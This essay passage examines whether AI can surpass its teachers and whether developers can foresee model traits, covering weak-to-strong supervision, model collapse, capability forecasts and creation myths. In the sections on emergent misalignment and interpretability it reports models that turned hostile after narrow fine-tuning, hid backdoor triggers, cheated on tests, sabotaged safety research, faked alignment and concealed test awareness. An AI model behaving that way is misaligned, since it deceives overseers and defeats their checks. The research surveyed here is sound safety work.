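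Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but selection can still work if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 50% across both subjects. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject and the other writes the remaining 10%, a model that samples from that text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on both. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the proof that sampling can't outperform the experts assumed that questions go to experts at random.

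In the invented world, selection brought models close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts, even if each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects outside their own. No single person could discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, but somebody already knew the answer to each question, and selection is probably how a chatbot can discuss all three.

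Generalization is needed for questions that no expert can answer. One expert might know only which firm employs Ana, and another only who founded that firm, so neither can name the founder of Ana's employer. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for shortcuts such as giving the most common name of the right type. It had learned nearly all the individual facts but usually failed to combine them. Varying the wording of the facts in training raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%, though Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each step.

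A discovery can come from combining known facts that no one has put together before. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while others linked the opposite changes to Raynaud's disease, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, although no published work had connected the two. Abreu and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can make connections of this general kind, but not reliably.

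### Strong students with weak supervisors

In these experiments the model had many teachers to combine. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student whose only supervisor is a weaker model. Working at OpenAI, they wanted a stand-in for a future in which people supervise machines cleverer than themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
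2. Train a much larger model on those labels. This student has already learned from a huge amount of text.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on what it could achieve.

They then measure how much of the gap the student has closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

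Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes eliciting "most of GPT-4's capabilities", which fits the language questions much better than the other tasks. The poor result on chatbot replies matters most for control, because developers use such predictions to train models to behave as people want.

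Given unlimited labels, a student would learn to fit them perfectly, copying all of its supervisor's errors and recovering nothing. In practice the training is short, and the larger students copied fewer of the errors. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the errors. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by also rewarding the student for making confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

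A student can also end up worse than its supervisor. In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) instead used a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs to label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than the supervisor. People could face the same difficulty, for example when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several supervisors, starting with the examples on which they all agreed, and adjusting the weight given to each supervisor during training.

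Mathematical reasoning is another weakness. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) report in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve at mathematical reasoning when it trained on weaker models' answers to school mathematics problems. They also prove that in their theoretical model some error remains however many weak labels the strong model trains on, even if it first tries to improve them. This limit applies only to those methods. Another procedure does reach the right answer in the same theoretical model, though it may be impractical for real tasks.

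### Whether the supervisor adds ability or draws it out

Burns and colleagues think the weak supervisor teaches the student very little. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably already learned a lot about judging whether code does what a user asked. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities the task requires.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues tested how a student's prior knowledge affects whether it surpasses its teacher. They used copies of two language models saved at different points in their initial training on text, 154 of one and 317 of the other. Each copy then learned to predict human preferences from a weaker model's labels. The earliest copies failed to surpass the weaker model. Later copies surpassed it, and then the improvement levelled off. If the labels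 had supplied the ability, the early copies should have gained from them too.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a proof of how this could work in a simple two-layer network. It treats a skill as a direction in a d-dimensional space and assumes that earlier training has narrowed the student's search to a region with only s dimensions. The weak supervisor's labels then lead the student to the right direction, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), however large d is. Because of that assumption, the proof shows how labels can draw out an ability but not that they always do.

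Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved that a student with no earlier training, starting from random parameters, can beat its supervisor in an artificial task. Suppose a picture of a dog may show its face, its tail or both, and the supervisor can recognise only faces. It labels pictures with both features correctly because of the face. From these pictures the student learns that tails go with the label "dog", and it can then recognise a dog from its tail alone. The new ability came from the pictures, which contained a pattern the supervisor could not use. In their experiments with plenty of data, the student lost this advantage when it was trained until it matched every label the supervisor gave.

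A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will teach. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. For example, a student that can draw only straight lines can't copy a wobble in its teacher's lines, but it will copy a tilt. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to tell whether a student will gain from its supervisors. Some correct labels are necessary, and people may not have any for work beyond human ability.

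These results are weaker evidence against the limit claim than the name "weak-to-strong" suggests. GPT-4 surpassed the small model that labelled its examples, but it had already learned from the writing of many people, some of whom could answer the questions, so it may not have surpassed all its teachers. The results are more relevant to control, because they suggest that a supervisor can sometimes direct abilities it lacks.

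### What small models and artificial tasks leave out

In the denoising test, Abreu and colleagues gave their simulated experts independent errors, whereas real people read the same newspapers and repeat one another's mistakes. The invented world also has a correct answer to every question, and chess players have ratings, but wisdom and moral judgement have no agreed score, so nobody could say whether a model had surpassed its teachers in them by the experiments' definition. Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy also leaves out what they call skill discovery, in which a model develops an ability that none of its sources had. Experiments on imitation alone therefore can't show how likely a large model is to do that.

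Burns and colleagues warn that their results with small models may also overstate how well people could supervise superhuman machines. Their student models had not already learned to imitate small models, but a future system will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It may therefore predict human errors very easily and reproduce them when people train it. Its most advanced abilities may also be harder to draw out, because human text would contain no examples of them.

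They ran one check on the second worry, using an image model that had learned from pictures without labels. They then trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012, and it still did much better than AlexNet. That is encouraging, but classifying pictures is very different from judging a million lines of code.

### Models that learn from models

The sceptic's main experimental evidence comes from repeated imitation. One model learns from human data and produces new data, a second model learns from that new data, and so on. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), following a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, describes model collapse as a progressive loss of quality and diversity over generations. The last models produce uniform and often meaningless output.

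Rare information is especially easy to lose. Suppose 1% of human sentences mention some unusual disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn about it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this kind of sampling error along with two other errors, which occur when a model is too simple to represent the data and when training fails to find the best settings. All three build up over the generations.

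Researchers have seen the decline in models that produce images, code and text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), language models in this loop can stay fluent while getting more facts wrong. A low temperature should speed up the loss, because it favours common answers over rare ones. Favouring common answers helps in weak players' chess, where many of the rare moves are blunders, but many rare facts are true. The decline also suggests that a model can't keep surpassing its teachers by repeatedly voting among them, because once one model has turned their varied answers into a single answer, its successor has no disagreement to learn from.

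The severity of model collapse depends on what happens to the human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* calls collapse inevitable when each generation learns only from the output of models, and reports that even a small share of such output can cause it. But developers have no reason to discard their human data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that adding generated data to the old data can have very different results from replacing the old data, although adding it prevents collapse only under certain conditions. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic test, in which each generation also gets new human data, but in a shrinking share of the total. It counts the generations before performance falls below a set level.

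Researchers disagree about whether keeping the human data prevents collapse or only delays it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work on both sides, including a study in which the error levelled off and another in which collapse persisted even though real data was mixed with generated data. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could be better than its predecessor and still count as collapsed.

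One would expect the decline from the data processing inequality. AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games but avoided the decline because the rules of Go separated good play from bad. Models that learn from generated text need a similar outside test. Developers can remove errors from the next model's training data by keeping only the proofs that Lean accepts. But if they select the text that looks most typical, they lose the rare cases even faster, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can accelerate collapse.

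## How well makers have predicted their own AI systems

Experiments can explain afterwards why a learner surpassed its teachers. To test the foresight claim, one has to look at what people predicted beforehand.

Before training a language model, developers have predicted its average error on text very precisely. They have predicted its overall ability compared with other models only roughly, and have done much worse with particular skills and traits, such as whether the model can multiply large numbers or will deceive its users.

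### Average error

The average error is the score that training reduces, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct next word. It falls in a very regular way as developers use more computation, and researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote it in roughly this form:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is the average error and C is the amount of computation. Researchers find a, b and c by training much smaller models. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computation they used, because even the best possible model couldn't predict with certainty every word a writer will choose.

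Suppose c, the unavoidable error, is 1, and three small models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have errors of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. Subtracting c leaves 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the avoidable error. A model trained with a million units should have an avoidable error of 2 × 0.8⁶, or about 0.52, and a total error of about 1.52.

The million-unit model uses 10,000 times as much computation as the largest of the three. OpenAI made a forecast across a similar gap in computation shortly after GPT-4's training began. It predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of the company's own code very accurately, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

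Few users care about this number, though. In the example, the typical probability of the right word rises from about 10% to about 22%, and nobody could tell from that whether the model can find a bug in a program. OpenAI therefore also tried to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

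Extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction for another task, which was to judge whether someone had been wise to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they more often called a foolish bet wise if it paid off. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

### Overall ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A line rising at that rate from the score of o1-mini, one of those first models, reaches about 161 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

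That is a good fit, but Epoch already had these scores when it calculated the rate, so the fit is not a successful forecast. Later models are a better test. The same line gives about 167 for 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored 174. That put it about six months ahead of the line. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research but caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

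An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the trend had already sped up once, in April 2024, when the best models went from improving by about 8 points a year to about 15. If the index had existed then, a forecaster extending the older trend from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 would have expected a score of about 145 by June 2026. The actual score was almost 18 points higher, which is more than a year's progress even at the new rate.

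Whether a straight line will predict future progress depends on why progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to the AI coding programs its researchers now use. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to the large-scale reasoning training that had sped up OpenAI. If so, each company has had one jump and progress may be steady again, but if AI is speeding up the research, progress could keep accelerating.

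A single index also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led the index, it was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. A developer who had correctly predicted both models' overall scores could still have chosen the weaker one for writing software.

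### Scored forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

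Of these groups, the company heads are closest to being makers of the systems. They had probably seen models that outsiders had not, but they also had a commercial reason to promise a lot.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

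He gives two main reasons. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like in test scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but early on, doubling from 2% to 4% is as large a step as doubling from 10% to 20%.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its models' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

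People still made this mistake after the Navier–Stokes result. The evening before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from proving it. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Some people forecast the same period well. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and expecting very fast progress, made predictions for the end of 2025. These are their median forecasts for five tests:

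| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, for which Todd later predicted a lower score, and for a later date. They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could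 help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 16 months.

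Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares estimates of the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

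This agrees with Hong's (2026) report that none of the AI models Epoch tried on its own work met the standard for employees. So most people have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but those who used test results to predict how well it would do ordinary work have often overestimated its performance. High revenue from AI models complicates this, because customers presumably would not pay so much for models that did well only on tests.

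### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Developers could forecast a model's overall score perfectly and still not know which new things it could do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, small versions of the language model GPT-3 scored near zero on short sums, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. For another family of models, the rise came at about 68 billion.

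Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a model's abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how its answers are scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and the answer counts as correct only if all ten digits are right. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, that chance goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a graph of the scores shows a sharp jump even though the model has improved gradually.

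When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's sums, the sudden rise became smooth. They also used more test questions and found that the small models were right slightly more often than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by marking them more harshly.

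"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" showed that a sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change in the model. But scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers often measures what people care about. A customer who needs a correct bank balance gets little from one with nine of its ten digits right. And even if a score that gives partial credit improves smoothly, it helps forecasters only if they know to track it before the ability appears.

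Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their average error instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their average error fell below a certain level, even with more lenient scoring. That level was similar for models of different sizes, so developers can watch for it.

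In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) could sometimes predict when larger models would start to manage a task without extra training on it. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the sudden rise in performance happen at a lower level of general ability, and based their predictions on the size of this shift. Their best predictions were for models trained with about four times as much computation as the small ones. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's average error from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its computation.

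Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier results for many tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in how researchers set up an experiment could alter the trend completely. The dispute over whether abilities really appear suddenly therefore matters less for prediction than it first seemed, because developers often can't predict the trend whether it is sudden or gradual.

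### Broad misbehaviour from training on insecure code

Traits are even harder to predict, because a developer may not know which ones to ask about. The best-documented surprise is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts behaving badly in general (Betley, Tan et al., *Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, and fine-tuned it (gave the finished model further training) on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and an assistant supplied code with a security flaw, such as one that lets an intruder read a database, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

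They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were clearly bad. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, chose Nazi leaders as guests for a dinner party, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen beforehand, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were bad, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

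Betley and colleagues used several controls to find the cause:

- A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding practice alone was not responsible.
- Another model trained on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. It did not become misaligned either. The flawed code seems to have mattered because supplying it secretly was a harmful thing to do.
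- A third model learned to comply with harmful requests. It went along with far more of them than the insecure-code model, which usually refused, but it gave far fewer bad answers to ordinary questions. So the training on insecure code had not simply removed GPT-4o's safeguards.

In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave bad answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it. Testers who did not know the phrase would have thought the model was safe.

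Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers to find out whether specialists had expected this. They mixed their real results into a long list of possible experiments and outcomes and asked how surprising each would be. Even with the real results described to them, the researchers found them very surprising, particularly the hostility to humans and the admiration for Nazis. This is good evidence that specialists had not expected the effect, though it doesn't show that nobody could have worked it out.

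Researchers at OpenAI soon found at least part of the explanation (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Inside affected models, they identified a pattern of activity that, in ordinary text, was strongest when the model read the words of villains and other immoral characters. Increasing this activity in a normal model made it misbehave, and reducing it in a misaligned model improved its behaviour. Training on insecure code had apparently pushed the model towards the sort of character who would write it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse the misalignment.

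In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied why a model's behaviour gets worse in general instead of the model learning only to write bad code. They used models trained on bad medical advice. They could produce a model that was bad only at medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad change needed a smaller adjustment to the model to fit the training data, so ordinary training tended to find it first.

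The effect also occurs when nobody intends to train a model on bad behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tests where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to sabotage research on AI safety and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. This fits the result of the control experiment in which a user had a good reason to want insecure code.

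Developers failed to foresee emergent misalignment, but researchers could partly correct that failure within a year. Developers who know about the problem can test for it and change their training to avoid it.

### Looking inside a model

If makers could read a model's traits from its parameters and internal activity, they could discover those traits before releasing it, even if they hadn't predicted them before training. A tester might also see the dangerous pattern without happening to type the trigger phrase.

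Anthropic traced the steps of a model's reasoning in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), and understanding them took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Models now routinely work through thousands of words.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into research that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

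The need for such tools is growing. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

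*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising method for turning a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of numbers taken from inside the original, and a second copy is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to contain a lot of information about what the numbers represent.

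Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. Developers need to know about such cases because a model may behave better in a test than in use. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

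Some researchers are more hopeful that networks can be fully understood. Many had come to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same artificial neuron, after finding one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this mostly resulted from poor network designs and weak tools. In the last layer of one old image network, almost no neurons made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% did. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, people who knew what each neuron responds to could not immediately predict how billions of parameters would act together in a new situation.

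### Wrong dates and unforeseen behaviour

The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in about 2054 were wrong by 28 years, but they had been asked about the right event and could imagine a machine doing it. Similarly, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) credits Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with foreseeing that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. Kokotajlo's predictions about politics and culture mostly failed.

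Emergent misalignment was a different sort of failure, because specialists did not expect that kind of training to produce that kind of behaviour at any date. Nardo points out that some people had predicted misalignment in general by reasoning about it, years before there were models to test. But they had not predicted that training a model to write insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler.

The record therefore shows that the foresight claim, that makers cannot tell what qualities their creation will have, is too broad. Makers can predict a good deal about how capable a model will be, though they are often off by a year or more. The record does support a narrower claim, that they cannot reliably list a new model's particular skills and traits before they have trained and tested it. Failing to foresee a skill or trait matters more for control than getting a date wrong, because a company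 is unlikely to have a test for something nobody has thought of. If a company expects a dangerous ability in 2030 and gets it in 2027, it has less time than it planned for, but it may already have a test ready.

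## Stories of creations that escape their creators

People can look in stories for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They have told stories about artificial creatures for at least 2,700 years, and they still mention Prometheus, the golem and Frankenstein when they argue about machines. The stories differ a good deal, and in some of them the creation never escapes.

### Prometheus and Pandora

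The Greek poet Hesiod tells the story of Prometheus in *Works and Days*, a poem from about 700 BC. Zeus hides fire from human beings because Prometheus has tricked him, and Prometheus steals it back. Zeus then orders the other gods to make something harmful that people will welcome. Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, moulds a young woman named Pandora out of earth and water, Athena teaches her to weave, and Hermes gives her a deceitful nature. Zeus sends her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus.

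Prometheus warns his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus. When Zeus sends Pandora, Epimetheus accepts her anyway and understands his mistake only afterwards. Pandora takes the lid off a great jar, and diseases and other troubles spread over the earth, leaving only Hope inside.

The fire in this story never gets out of control. Zeus punishes people for having it, and in another of Hesiod's poems he also chains up Prometheus and sends an eagle to eat his liver. Pandora, the artificial person, does what Zeus made her to do. The harm comes from Zeus, who intended it, and from a man who ignored a warning. Only the jar resembles later worries about technology, because nobody can put the diseases back.

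Later writers made Prometheus the creator of the human race. In one possible account given by the Roman poet Ovid in his *Metamorphoses*, from about AD 8, Prometheus mixes earth with rainwater and shapes it to look like the gods. In time people turn to violence and greed, and Jupiter, the Roman Zeus, manages to remove them only by drowning all but two. The survivors throw stones over their shoulders, and the stones become new people.

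### The golem and the enchanted broom

In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. The German scholar Jacob Grimm published a short version of the story in 1808. The maker prays and fasts for days, then speaks the name of God over the figure, and it comes alive. It can't speak, but it understands orders and does the housework. It has the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", written on its forehead. It grows every day until it is stronger than anyone in the house. Its owner then rubs out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead", and the golem turns back into clay.

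One owner carelessly lets his golem grow so tall that he can't reach the letter on its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he rubs out the letter. The golem turns to clay, falls on him and crushes him.

This golem always obeys its owner. It bends down when he tells it to, and erasing the letter on its forehead stops it. But it keeps growing taller, so the longer he waits, the harder the letter is to reach and the more dangerous the golem is to stop.

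The golem became dangerous only in later versions of the legend. In a much older story in the Talmud, a sage makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the first legends of a golem servant who grows until he threatens the household were told about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland who died in 1583. The best-known version, in which the golem of Rabbi Loew of Prague runs wild on the Sabbath, appeared in print only in the nineteenth century.

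In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice", 1797), an apprentice uses his absent master's spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops it. As the house floods, he splits the broom with an axe, and both halves get up and fetch water. The master comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words.

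Goethe took the plot from Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD. In Lucian's version, a man called Eucrates overhears an Egyptian magician's spell and uses it on a pestle, with the same result. When a listener asks whether he can still do the trick, Eucrates says he can start the pestle but not stop it, so he would flood the house. Lucian put the story in a dialogue about people who tell ridiculous lies, and no sensible character believes it.

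### *Frankenstein*

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a man and brings him to life. He makes the creature about eight feet tall because smaller parts would slow his work. It is also faster than a person and better able to stand cold and hunger. Victor finds the living creature so horrible that he runs away from it.

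At first, the creature does not want to hurt anyone. He learns to talk by secretly watching a family, gathers firewood for them at night and reads Milton's *Paradise Lost*. When he shows himself, they drive him out. He saves a girl from drowning, and a man with her shoots him. He kills Victor's young brother only after this. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, and he offers to leave for South America for ever if Victor will make him a companion.

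Victor agrees and starts work, but then worries that he can't predict what the second creature will do. She might be worse than the first, she will not have agreed to the bargain, and the two might have children. He tears her apart while the first creature watches through the window. The creature murders Victor's closest friend and then his bride, and Victor dies in the Arctic trying to catch him.

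In *Frankenstein*, the creature blames Victor for abandoning him, and the events largely support him, though readers often take the novel as a warning against making such a creature at all. Victor's one attempt at caution, destroying the unfinished second creature, leads to two of the murders. He foresees several dangers from a second creature but doesn't think enough about how the first will react.

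### Butler's machines and Čapek's robots

Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He pointed out that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and he suggested they would be humanity's successors. No battle would be needed, because people would depend on machines more each year and spend more time looking after them, until people were to machines as horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought the machines would probably treat people well.

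Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately. If people could not do that, he added, it proved that they were already the machines' servants. It is hard to tell how serious he was. He used the idea again in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a company makes robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers. Robots replace human labour, people stop having children, and governments buy robots as soldiers. A scientist at the company secretly makes some of the robots more like humans because a woman called Helena pities them. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except a builder who still works with his hands.

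The managers see trouble coming but keep selling robots. Near the end, one of them says that demand, not the managers, controlled production. The robots win, but Helena has burned the only instructions for making them, and they can't reproduce. They will die out unless two of the newest models, who have fallen in love, can have children.

| Story | What the creation does better than its maker | Cause of the harm | Whether anyone can stop it |
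|---|---|---|---|
| Hesiod's fire and Pandora | Nothing | Theft, then Zeus's revenge | No, the diseases stay loose |
| Ovid's clay humans | Nothing | Human violence and greed | Jupiter drowns nearly all of them |
| Grimm's golem | Size and strength | Growth, and the owner's delay | Yes, but it kills the owner |
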